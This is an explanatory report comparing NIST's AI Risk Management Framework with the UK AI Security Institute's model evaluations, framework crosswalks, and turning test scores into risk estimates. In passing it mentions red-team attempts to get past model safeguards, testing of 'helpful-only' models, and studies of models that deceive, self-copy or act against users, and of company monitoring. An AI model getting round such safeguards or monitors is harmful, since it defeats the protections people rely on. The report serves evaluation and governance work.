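# Aligning AI risk management with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and UK model evaluations

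## What NIST's framework and the UK institute's tests are for

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests the most capable AI models, sometimes before their makers release them. An organisation that builds or uses AI may describe its risk management in NIST's terms while relying on a model that AISI has tested. It then has to work out where the AISI test result belongs in its own records.

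### The AI RMF

Congress asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), it is meant to help organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems manage the risks and promote trustworthy AI. NIST argues that AI needs a separate guide because it fails differently from ordinary software. The data behind a system can change over time and alter its behaviour in unexpected ways, and failures can be hard to spot. The risks also depend partly on who operates the system and in what social setting.

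NIST's Information Technology Laboratory led the writing of the framework, according to the agency's main page on it, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The work took 18 months. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed, according to a page of the same title in NIST's AI Resource Center.

NIST's framework is voluntary. NIST wrote it for every sector and every use of AI, so a bank with a credit-scoring model and a company with a chatbot work from the same text. The text is therefore general, and each user has to supply the detail.

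The first part of the document explains how to think about AI risk and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system works correctly and consistently, is safe, withstands attacks and failures, and protects privacy. People can find out about it and know who is accountable for it, and they can understand its outputs. It also treats people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check. The second part is the Core, which is what most people mean when they talk about "using" the AI RMF. Its four functions divide into 19 categories, which divide into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should achieve, but doesn't specify how to achieve it. The table takes its counts, and one subcategory from each function, from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

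| Function | What it deals with | Categories | Subcategories | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities, culture | 6 | 19 | Govern 4.3: practices that "enable AI testing, identification of incidents, and information sharing" |
| Map | Purpose, context, possible impacts | 5 | 18 | Map 1.5: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" |
| Measure | Testing, and tracking risks over time | 4 | 22 | Measure 2.6: "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance" |
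| Manage | Deciding, responding, recovering | 4 | 13 | Manage 1.1: "whether its development or deployment should proceed" |

The last three examples together compare an organisation's residual risk with its risk tolerance. Risk tolerance is the level of risk the organisation has decided to accept, and residual risk is what remains after its protections are in place. Under Map, the organisation writes down its tolerance. Under Measure, it shows that the residual risk stays within that tolerance, and under Manage, it decides whether to go ahead. NIST gives no figure for the tolerance, so the comparison depends entirely on a limit the organisation set for itself.

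Users can take the functions in almost any order, and smaller organisations may use only some of the categories. NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". But it expects most users to set up Govern first and then turn to Map, because Map should give them enough information for an initial decision on whether to build or deploy the system. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests practical steps for each outcome, and those are voluntary too.

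NIST's framework covers testing mostly under Measure and calls it TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. (Verification usually means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use.) NIST says an organisation should test before deployment and regularly afterwards, and report the uncertainty along with the result. It should keep records of its test sets and tools (Measure 2.1), test in conditions similar to those of real use (Measure 2.3) and check whether its tests are effective (Measure 2.13). It should also bring in assessors who did not build the system, from another part of the organisation or from outside (Measure 1.3), and write down the risks that it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1).

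The Core contains no test questions, scoring scheme or pass mark. An organisation can meet every outcome under Measure with tests of its own design, so two organisations that meet them all may have measured quite different things.

Profiles fill in some of the missing detail by adapting the functions, categories and subcategories to one setting or application, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. An organisation can write its own, and NIST has written some for general use. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST published on 26 July 2024, matters most for makers and users of chatbots and similar systems. It helps organisations identify the risks specific to generative AI and proposes actions to address them. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note, an early outline, for another profile on critical infrastructure. It also publishes crosswalks, tables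 that pair elements of the AI RMF with those of other frameworks.

### The unfinished revision

Version 1.0 of the framework is still current in December 2026, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has not released an "AI RMF 2.0", although some websites describe one as published. It still displays the notice "A revised version is in progress" above the text of version 1.0.

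The instruction affects only a small part of the Core. Govern 3 opens with workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, Govern 3.1 recommends a diverse team, and Map 1.2 mentions demographic diversity. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, might also be removed, although the Core's tables do not mention climate change by name. They do not mention misinformation by name either, and nothing in the instruction concerns how organisations test.

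NIST may change more than the White House asked for. Even a light edit could cause trouble for anyone who keeps records by subcategory number. If NIST deleted Measure 2.12 and renumbered the measures after it, the outcome previously recorded as "Measure 2.13" would have a new number. Writing the framework version next to the number avoids the problem.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government launched AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), its first full account of its methods, lists three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the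 public.

That account also sets out what the institute meant to test for. Misuse came first, particularly chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, where AISI judged that the harm could be very large. It also planned to study AI's effects on individuals and society, as well as autonomous systems, meaning models that act online with little supervision and might copy themselves, deceive people or build more capable models. The programme has since widened. AISI's online publication list, which ran to late October 2026, still has plenty on cyber and on chemistry and biology, but it also includes studies of fraud, persuasion, whether models act against their users' intentions, and the monitoring systems that AI companies run internally.

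AISI cannot test every model. In 2024 it chose which to test based on how accessible each model would be and how likely it was to have harmful abilities. AISI estimated that likelihood using the computing power used in training as a rough guide.

All this work uses two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In an early example, AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a set of language models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections prevent misuse. Before the 2023 summit, AISI and the company Faculty AI tried to get past the safeguards of language models. Basic prompting worked immediately, and more sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours. Those models are long out of date, but the examples show why the two measurements need separate reports. A high capability score does not show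 whether an ordinary user could get at the capability.

AISI's October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the techniques in more detail. The one that takes the fewest resources is the automated test, in which a model answers questions or completes tasks and another model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. AISI checks these automatic graders against human scores. Automated tests let AISI test broadly, but it concedes that they do not mirror real use and should not be the sole basis for strong claims.

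Agent evaluations are more demanding automated tests. Testers give the model tools and a procedure for correcting its own errors, then set it a task with many steps. AISI often uses "capture the flag" challenges, a computer security format in which the agent has to find a hidden item, the flag, in a target computer system. Scoring is simple because the agent either finds the flag or does not.

Other techniques need people. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. They may work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal like making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. This gives a closer look at the model but covers less, and the testers usually run each scenario only once. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with existing tools such as internet search. They come closest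 to measuring whether the model makes a malicious person more dangerous than a search engine already does. They are also slow, and the testers have to find tasks that are harmless but still informative.

In 2024, AISI planned to combine these methods in tiers. A light tier of automated tests would take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these tests showed a worrying jump, a standard tier would add another week or two of manual work. An elevated tier, with full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, could take several weeks. Much of the manual work goes into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. A weak score after little elicitation may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. AISI called the tiers a work in progress and did not know how reliably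 a light test would catch what a deeper one would find.

The institute writes its tests in Inspect, a software framework that it built and released as open source in April 2024. Inspect handles prompts, multi-turn conversations, the tools an agent may use, and grading. In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, and it has since released tools for isolating agents and reading their transcripts. Any company can therefore use the same evaluation software as the British government, though it cannot run all the same tests because AISI keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent developers from tailoring their models to them.

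AISI does not certify models or declare them safe. In its 2024 account, it says that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'", that its evaluations are not comprehensive safety assessments, and that its feedback carries no warranty of accuracy. It describes itself as a secondary check and says it is not a regulator. In its October 2024 post, AISI explains that the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification. Its publications since then cover test reports, tools, research and partnerships, but no certificate or approval scheme.

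### The American counterpart

The United States also has a testing body, within NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and adjusted its priorities. According to a summary of the announcement by SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, CAISI was to be industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research, make voluntary agreements with developers, and help write guidelines on the security of AI systems.

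An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI was renamed again, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The relabelling is patchy, and NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which had its new title by 30 September 2026, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. Most documents about the centre's work predate the order and use CAISI.

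CAISI is part of NIST, which also publishes the AI RMF, so a reader who sees "NIST" on a title page can mistake a CAISI document for part of the framework. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory led the framework's development, while CAISI evaluates models. SSTI's summary of the 2025 announcement describes the laboratory as another part of NIST that CAISI is to work with on voluntary standards. CAISI's own guidance covers testing and incidents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on uplift studies, which CAISI opened for public comment on 24 November 2026. That draft is separate from the AI RMF revision.

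CAISI and AISI have tested models together since 2024, but CAISI receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same report describes a centre that had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim about publishing needs some qualification, because NIST's list of updates includes the new guidance and an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August 2026. Still, anyone who relies on government test results should expect fewer of them from Washington than from London, and on a less predictable schedule.

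### Outcomes and findings

The AI RMF lists outcomes for an organisation to reach, while AISI produces findings about particular models. Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on a commercial language model. The insurer uses the AI RMF by examining its own product, its customers and staff, and how much risk it will accept. NIST does not inspect the assistant. AISI may have tested the underlying model's skill at cyber-attacks or the strength of its safeguards without knowing about the insurer.

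If AISI reports that the model completed a difficult cyber task, the insurer can file that result as evidence under Measure. The result does not yet satisfy Measure 2.6, because AISI has not said how much risk an insurer should tolerate or how the assistant's own controls affect that risk. The finding also applies only to the version of the model that AISI tested, with the tools and computing time the testers gave it. Under Measure 2.4, the insurer must still monitor the system in production for as long as the assistant is in use.

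## How mappings between frameworks are made and what they show

An insurer that files an AISI result under the AI RMF's Measure function is making a mapping, because it has decided that a finding about a model bears on an outcome in the framework. Standards bodies and companies map whole documents to each other and usually publish the result as a crosswalk, often just two columns of reference numbers. Two items on the same row are ones that whoever made the table thought were related, but a reader has to read both documents to find out how.

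NIST has a fuller method, which Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other subjects too. They complain that people often map one document to another without saying who needs the result or why, so users have to guess what each pairing means.

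### Making a mapping

A mapping begins with a written purpose, which can be a single sentence. Scarfone and colleagues want the mapper to settle who will use the mapping, why they would want it, what kinds of item it will pair, which way it runs and how complete it will be. The insurer might write that its risk team needs to know which published AISI findings help show that the claims assistant meets the outcomes under Measure. That purpose rules out a good deal, including everything under Govern.

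The mapper then chooses the items to pair, which Scarfone and colleagues call concepts. A concept can be a requirement, an outcome, a technique, a role or almost anything else that a document defines. The AI RMF offers four levels of detail: functions, categories, subcategories and, in the Generative AI Profile, suggested actions. Existing crosswalks use all four. The revised NIST-hosted crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to AI risk management, uses whole functions. INCITS's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005* (2025), from a US committee on information technology standards, uses categories. Microsoft's crosswalk to another ISO standard uses subcategories, and Singapore's latest uses individual actions. A finer mapping takes much longer to make and may give users detail that they neither need nor want. Scarfone and colleagues also advise recording only the strongest direct relationships,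 because a table that includes every faint connection loses its value.

The mapper next chooses a relationship style, a fixed way of describing how two items relate. A plain crosswalk records only that a relationship exists. It suits a mapper who is short of time or only wants to point readers to more information on a topic. With a crosswalk, readers can rely only on the written purpose to understand what the pairings mean.

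A supportive mapping shows how one item helps to achieve another. The mapper can add a property to each such pair. "Example of" means the first item is one way to achieve the second, but not the only way. "Integral to" means the first is necessary to achieve the second. "Precedes" means the first must be in place before work on the second can start. The mapper can also label items as identical, equivalent or contradictory.

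Scarfone and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer could use this style to map test results for a cryptographic module to the requirements of a federal standard, which is close to what the insurer wants to do. Most AISI findings would count as "example of" support for a Measure outcome, since the insurer could use other tests instead. The insurer still has to pick the right outcome. Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, is about whether the insurer's own system can withstand an attack. AISI's safeguard evaluations would match it better than AISI's cyber capability tests, which measure how well a model can attack something else.

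Set-theory mapping borrows from the branch of mathematics that deals with collections and their overlaps. The mapper treats each item as a collection of content and picks one of five relations. The table below illustrates each relation with an AI RMF subcategory. The items on the other side come from three places:

- IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a checklist for responsible AI from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority;
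- a Korean guide to developing trustworthy AI, which its publisher, the Telecommunications Technology Association, compares with NIST's framework in TTA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2024);
- a private catalogue of security controls, mapped in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026).

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | A: AI RMF subcategory | B: the other item |
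|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same content | Map 2.3, on scientific integrity and TEVV | AI Verify outcome 4.10, which has the same wording |
| Subset of | B has everything in A, and more | Measure 3.2, on tracking risks that are hard to measure | AI Verify process 4.7.1, which repeats Measure 3.2 and adds reasons for the tolerance level |
| Superset of | A has everything in B, and more | Govern 5.2, on building feedback into design | Korean item 12-2a, on a notification process for ethical issues |
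| Intersects with | Some overlap, and each has something extra | Govern 1.6, on an inventory of AI systems, with resources to match risk priorities | Control AAT-02, on an inventory that includes third-party AI |
| No relationship | No overlap | Measure 2.12, on environmental impact | Korean item 09-1a, on defences against model extraction |

The judgement on Govern 5.2 comes from TTA, and the one on Govern 1.6 comes from the Secure Controls Framework. The others are based on reading the texts side by side.

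Each relation also needs a rationale, because two items can be equal in one respect and different in another. A syntactic comparison is based only on wording, a semantic one on meaning, and a functional one on the results of carrying out the items. For example, NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks contain nearly identical items on managing credentials, one for "users" and the other for "individuals". The two items intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use those words for the same people.

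Before mapping everything, the mapper should try a sample and have other experts review it, which limits the effect of one person's bias. The mapper should also write down the reason for each pairing. For example, Secure Controls Framework pairs Govern 1.1, under which legal requirements involving AI are "understood, managed, and documented", with a control for identifying, understanding, documenting and managing the legal requirements for AI and autonomous technologies. The control seems to contain all of Govern 1.1, so most readers would probably call Govern 1.1 a subset. Secure Controls Framework instead labels the pair "intersects with" and gives it a strength of 5, while its equal and subset pairs get 10. The only rationale given is the word "functional", which doesn't show whether the label reflects a subtle difference or a mistake.

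"Intersects with" is the least informative of the labels for related items, because it doesn't specify what overlaps. Scarfone and colleagues therefore recommend using set theory to map documents that have few partial overlaps. Govern 1.3 is about matching the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance. The Secure Controls Framework lists eleven controls for it, ten of which are labelled only as intersecting with it.

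### The crosswalks on NIST's list

NIST keeps a public list of crosswalks to the AI RMF. In late June 2026, NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* had twelve entries from eight providers.

| Provider | What it compared with the AI RMF |
|---|---|
| NIST (3 entries) | A draft of ISO/IEC 23894, since superseded; AI Verify; a group of policy texts that includes the OECD's AI recommendation and the proposed EU AI Act |
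| INCITS (3 entries) | ISO/IEC 23894; ISO/IEC 42005; ISO 5338 and 5339 |
| IMDA, Singapore | AI Verify, through the Generative AI Profile |
| TTA, Korea | Its guidebook for developing trustworthy AI |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, UC Berkeley | Its own taxonomy of trustworthiness |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| BSA, a software trade association | Its own framework for building trust in AI |

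Five of the twelve entries concern ISO standards. That fits the roadmap for the AI RMF, in which alignment with international standards is a top priority (NIST, 2023). The Berkeley centre has also written a separate profile of the AI RMF for general-purpose models.

NIST's list of crosswalks has no entry for the evaluation work of the UK's AISI. (Japan's institute uses the same abbreviation.) NIST's entry rules do not obviously exclude it. The other document must be free to read online, and the crosswalk must reflect the AI RMF accurately and not advertise a product. AISI publishes its reports and many of its tests free of charge, and NIST evidently does not apply the first rule strictly, since its list includes standards that ISO sells. More likely, AISI has no suitable document to compare with the AI RMF. Other providers used standards, guidelines and policy texts, whose numbered requirements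 or principles stay the same for a few years. AISI publishes findings about models, which companies replace every few months. For now, an organisation that wants to connect AISI's findings to the AI RMF has to make the mapping itself.

NIST also warns that listing a crosswalk "does not imply NIST endorsement" of the other document, and does not mean that either document fully covers the other. Its staff check each submission against the entry rules before posting it, but the accuracy rule applies only to the AI RMF's side of the table.

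### Singapore's crosswalks to a testing framework

AI Verify brings the AI RMF closer to tests than anything else on the list. It has eleven principles, such as safety, security and fairness. IMDA sets outcomes for each principle, the processes that lead to them, and the evidence a company should hold. The company marks each process "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. Internal compliance teams and outside auditors can use the same checklist.

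IMDA and NIST made the first of the two crosswalks together in October 2023. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to how adopting one framework can help users meet the criteria of the other, but the table is too coarse for that. It pairs AI Verify with the AI RMF's 19 categories without describing how they are related. The row for Measure 2, the category that holds most of the AI RMF's testing outcomes, cites eleven of the twelve headings that AI Verify had at the time, so a user learns only that testing is related to nearly everything in AI Verify.

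IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is far more useful. It goes through the Generative AI Profile one suggested action at a time and gives the matching process in AI Verify. All four actions under Measure 2.3, on testing in conditions like those of real use, lead to process 4.1.1. There the user finds a procedure:

1. Choose benchmarks that suit the system's use, and prepare prompts that might draw out harmful answers.
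2. Write down the instructions for the red-teamers.
3. Run the benchmarks and the red teaming in a secure environment, at several points in development and in particular before release.
4. Have the people responsible for the system decide whether the scores are acceptable.

The evidence is a record of results from a testing tool. The first of the four actions also maps to process 6.1.1, in which testers add typing errors, synonyms or other noise to the benchmark prompts and measure the system again. Measure 2.3 contains none of this detail, so the crosswalk saves its user work here.

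Like the AI RMF, though, the procedure has no pass mark. The system's owner, product manager or risk team judges the scores.

The codes also make the matching look more exact than it is. Nine suggested actions from six subcategories map to process 4.1.1. Those subcategories cover performance, safety, security, transparency and accountability, privacy, and fairness. A company could run one red-teaming exercise on toxic language, trace the rows back from 4.1.1, and enter the result under all six. The exercise might produce no evidence about privacy, depending on its prompts, and the crosswalk has no column for recording whether it did.

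A crosswalk can also lack a row for a subject that both frameworks cover. The 2025 crosswalk has no rows for Map 1.5 (risk tolerance), Measure 2.4 (monitoring in production) or Manage 1.1 (the decision to proceed), because IMDA mapped the Profile's actions and the Profile does not propose actions for every subcategory. AI Verify's process 6.7.1 still covers monitoring after a system goes live, and the evidence for process 4.3.1 includes a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable.

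AI Verify also covers some of the same subjects as AISI. The evidence for process 4.4.1 includes a pre-deployment assessment of whether people could misuse the model for cyber-attacks or to get information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that builds on another firm's model could reasonably include a published AISI report in that evidence, provided AISI tested the same version.

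A mapping also depends on which editions of the frameworks it compares. NIST's (2023) crosswalk cites "Reproducibility 3.14" and "Organisational Considerations 12.1", but in the current AI Verify the reproducibility outcomes stop at 3.12 and there is no twelfth principle. Anyone who keeps a mapping should therefore record the edition of both documents.

None of the crosswalk's rows is evidence that a company carries out a practice such as red-teaming. A completed AI Verify checklist provides some evidence, because a company needs documents to justify a "Yes". For some processes, the evidence is test results or logs. For others, it is a policy or procedure manual, which proves only that someone planned the practice. To find out whether staff follow the manual and whether doing so prevents harm, an assessor has to examine what happened when the system was in use.

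### Gaps and loose matches

Crosswalks are better at exposing missing topics, and Korea's is the most informative on the list for this purpose. TTA, which consulted NIST, looked in its own guidebook for a match to each of the 72 AI RMF subcategories, and in the AI RMF for a match to each of the guidebook's 67 items. Only four guidebook items, such as one on bias in the user interface, had no counterpart in the AI RMF, while TTA marked 19 AI RMF subcategories "No equivalent item".

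The 19 outcomes include Map 1.5 (setting a risk tolerance), Manage 1.1 (deciding whether to proceed) and Manage 1.4 (documenting residual risk). They also include two on the quality of testing, Measure 2.1 (recording test sets and tools) and Measure 2.13 (whether the tests are effective). The guidebook offers practical guidance to people who develop AI products, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But an organisation that used it alone would lack most of what it needs to compare its residual risk with its tolerance and act on the result.

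TTA matches Measure 2.6, under which residual risk must stay within the tolerance, to item 03-1b, which concerns whether the developer has obtained a simulator if the system needs a virtual test environment. A simulator may well help with safety testing, but it has no bearing on how much risk is acceptable. A count of matched rows would still show Measure 2.6 as covered. Eleven Korean items also sit under a single subcategory, Measure 2.9, on explaining the model and its output. Coverage percentages drawn from a table like this therefore mean very little.

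The direction of the comparison also changes the result. TTA explains in a footnote that where a Korean item covers only a small part of a broad subcategory, it links the two in the table that starts from the Korean guidebook but not in the table that starts from the AI RMF. Someone who used only one of the tables would miss this difference.

Microsoft's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST hosts, matches some items closely and others loosely. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI, and accredited bodies can certify an organisation against it. Govern 2.2, which is about training staff and partners in AI risk management, has a single match in the crosswalk, clause 7.2, "Competence". The two are clearly related but not equivalent, because an organisation can also get competent people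 by hiring them.

Measure 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience, has seven matches, including data for development, roles and responsibilities, alignment with other policies, and objectives for responsible use. Microsoft omits the standard's guidance on verification and validation here, though it cites that guidance for several neighbouring subcategories. An organisation could satisfy all seven matches without ever testing its own system by attacking it. For Measure 2.1, on documenting test sets and tools, the first match listed is "Communication of incidents", which is hard to explain, though more plausible matches on technical documentation and on verification follow.

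The table also contains errors. Clause B.2.2 is titled "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another. The only match for Map 1.5 is clause 6.1.1, which is titled "Objective" there but "General" in other rows. Microsoft's use of the final draft of the standard would not explain why the same clause has two titles in one table. A review that checks accuracy only on the AI RMF's side could easily miss such mistakes.

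A reported gap may also depend on how detailed the mapping was. According to a note on the ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk, that standard's clause 6.2, "Communication and consultation", has no counterpart in the AI RMF. Yet the AI RMF has a category, Govern 5, on engagement with the people who build, use or are affected by AI. The mapper compared the standard with the AI RMF's four functions, a level at which Govern 5 is easy to overlook. A blank in a crosswalk is a good reason to check the text, but it does not prove that a counterpart is missing.

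### Reconciling three frameworks

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) tries to fix crosswalks of this kind. Dhiman, a technical programme manager, writes about organisations that must deal with ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act at once. He argues that they tend to run separate programmes for certification, internal risk management and legal compliance, and so do much of the work three times.

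He used document analysis, extracting principles, roles, risk concepts, types of control and evidence requirements from the official texts and mapping them across the three frameworks. He then sorted the result into five layers and eight "governance domains". The layers are the ways the frameworks can differ: their purpose, what they govern, how they conceive of risk, their controls, and the evidence they produce. The domains are the subjects they share, such as data quality, human oversight and monitoring after release. He tried the scheme on two invented cases, a hospital system that prioritises scans and a bank's credit-scoring system.

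Dhiman is most convincing on the differences that a table of matching clauses cannot remove. The EU AI Act is legally binding, while the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary. An ISO certificate shows that an organisation runs a conforming management system, and presenting it as proof that a particular product complies with the Act would be, in his words, "a category error with liability consequences". The three also govern different things. The Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, the AI RMF organises the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's processes. A single activity may therefore need one record for the organisation and another for each product.

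The Act and the AI RMF also treat risk differently. Under the Act, a stand-alone system is high-risk mainly because its intended purpose appears on a list, whereas under the AI RMF the organisation maps and measures risk in context. A credit-scoring system is on the EU's list, so it stays legally high-risk even if the bank measures its residual risk as low. Dhiman advises recording both verdicts and never averaging them or letting one overwrite the other. The insurer could usefully do the same by recording an AISI finding beside its own verdict on the claims assistant.

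Dhiman's eight domains are less well supported. He calls them "regulation-stable", meaning that they should survive changes to deadlines and annexes, but he gives no test of this beyond his own reading of the texts and the related literature. The paper's table puts all 40 subcategories of Map and Measure in the domain of risk and impact assessment, which would give little help to a user deciding where to file a test result. Dhiman also offers a machine-readable version that traces each control back to its sources. He says that nobody has yet validated the taxonomy in the field. His claim that one set of controls and evidence could replace three is plausible, and he proposes to measure the savings on real systems in later work.

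### The UK's abandoned self-assessment tool

The British government once planned a self-assessment questionnaire for businesses that would have drawn on the AI RMF. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) put the tool, AI Management Essentials (AIME), out to consultation in November 2024. The law firm Burges Salmon's *UK AI Management Essentials tool published and public consultation open* lists ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act as AIME's main sources, and Tech Monitor quotes the government naming the same three.

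DSIT's borrowing from NIST is easy to see in places. The first question in DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)* is whether the organisation keeps a record of the AI systems it develops and uses, which is very close to NIST's Govern 1.6. In set theory terms the two intersect, because Govern 1.6 also covers the resources for keeping the inventory, and DSIT's record also includes impact assessments and technical documents. DSIT designed the tool to assess a company's processes, not to evaluate AI products.

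AIME was never finalised. DSIT's *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025) reports 65 responses, most of them favourable, but says that DSIT "will not be publishing AIME". Respondents found the language too technical for small firms and wanted different routes for organisations of different sizes and roles. DSIT now plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI. Some respondents asked for explicit links to legal standards and existing frameworks, but DSIT declined because there are so many and they change so quickly. The response is dated December 2025 but was published on 6 February 2026, according to DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool* page. Articles from 2024 and 2025 that describe AIME as forthcoming are out of date.

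In the consultation, organisations that, like the insurer, buy in ready-made models complained that they could not answer AIME's questions about data and bias because they often cannot see how the vendor trained or checked the model. AISI, which is part of DSIT, publishes findings on some of those models, but DSIT's response to the consultation does not mention those findings.

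## How testing capabilities differs from managing risk

If the insurer finds an AISI result for the exact model version behind its claims assistant and files it under a sensible subcategory, it will know something about what the model can do. To manage the risk, it also needs to know how often harm is likely to happen and how bad it would be, which a capability evaluation doesn't measure.

### From a test score to a risk

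NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the first chapter of the AI RMF, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Under Map 5.1, an organisation records both for each impact it identifies, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. NIST doesn't mention capability tests there, but its list of evidence ends with "other data", which could include them.

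An invented example shows how much such a test can establish. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain cyber-attack on small firms, and each success costs the victim £2 million. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed, so 10 attacks cause £20 million of harm. With help from a new model, 3% succeed, so 30 attacks cause £60 million. The model has therefore added 20 successful attacks and £40 million of harm a year.

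| Input | Value | Where the evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | Police and industry records, intelligence on attackers |
| Success rate without the model | 1% | Past attacks, or the comparison group in an uplift study |
| Success rate with the model | 3% | An uplift study or another realistic test |
| Harm per success | £2 million | Insurance claims, case histories |

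A test could supply only the success rates, and only if it resembles real attempts. A practice network with no defenders is an easier target than a firm whose staff might notice an intruder, so a model finding 60% of the hidden flags in such a network does not mean it would raise a criminal's success rate to 60%. To narrow this gap, AISI suggests matching tests to the attackers of concern, for instance by taking prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users if the worry is inexperienced attackers. It has also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of low ability in the others.

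Better testing would not reduce the uncertainty in the other two inputs. If there could plausibly be 500 to 2,000 attempts a year, and each success could cause £500,000 to £5 million in harm, the same rise in the success rate adds between £5 million and £200 million in harm a year. This fortyfold range does not include statistical uncertainty in the success rates.

The model may also change the number of attempts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where ransomware groups use AI to collect email addresses and write malware and convincing phishing messages. Each step takes less time and skill, so the groups attack more often and more successfully. If attempts in the example doubled to 2,000, total harm would reach £120 million, of which the model would have added £100 million. Someone who knew the success rates exactly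 but assumed 1,000 attempts would miss more than half of the added harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains calculations of this kind for nine attack scenarios. The researchers used four types of factor: the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. They first estimated the risk with little or no AI use, drawing on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then used indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate how AI changes the factors, and ran simulations with many random draws to get a range of outcomes for each scenario.

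Converting benchmark scores into real success rates depended heavily on judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which specialists give estimates and revise them after seeing the group's answers. Language models were also used to generate estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. This approach is reasonable given how little data exists on AI-assisted attacks, but it limits the reliability of the totals to that of the opinions used to calculate them.

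AISI wrote in 2024 that it "cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks" without detailed risk modelling, which means tracing the routes by which a capability could lead to harm. AISI notes that this often takes highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. A government body can get such information, but an insurer usually can't, so the insurer may see a published score without the analysis needed to interpret it.

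### Testing the ceiling and testing everyday use

Under Measure 2.3, an organisation demonstrates its system's performance in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". AISI often wants very different conditions. It asks developers for a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training to refuse harmful requests. It also asks to turn safeguards off and to fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks).

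Each choice suits its purpose. The insurer wants to know how its assistant will treat customers in ordinary use, with the insurer's own instructions, data and filters in place. If it tested a version with no filters and a set of hacking tools, it would learn about a product that none of its customers will use. AISI wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model for as long as it is available. Attackers may find a way past the safeguards, and other people keep improving the software around a model after its release. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, the best outside software of late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal set-up, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A test of the model as first released would have missed that gain.

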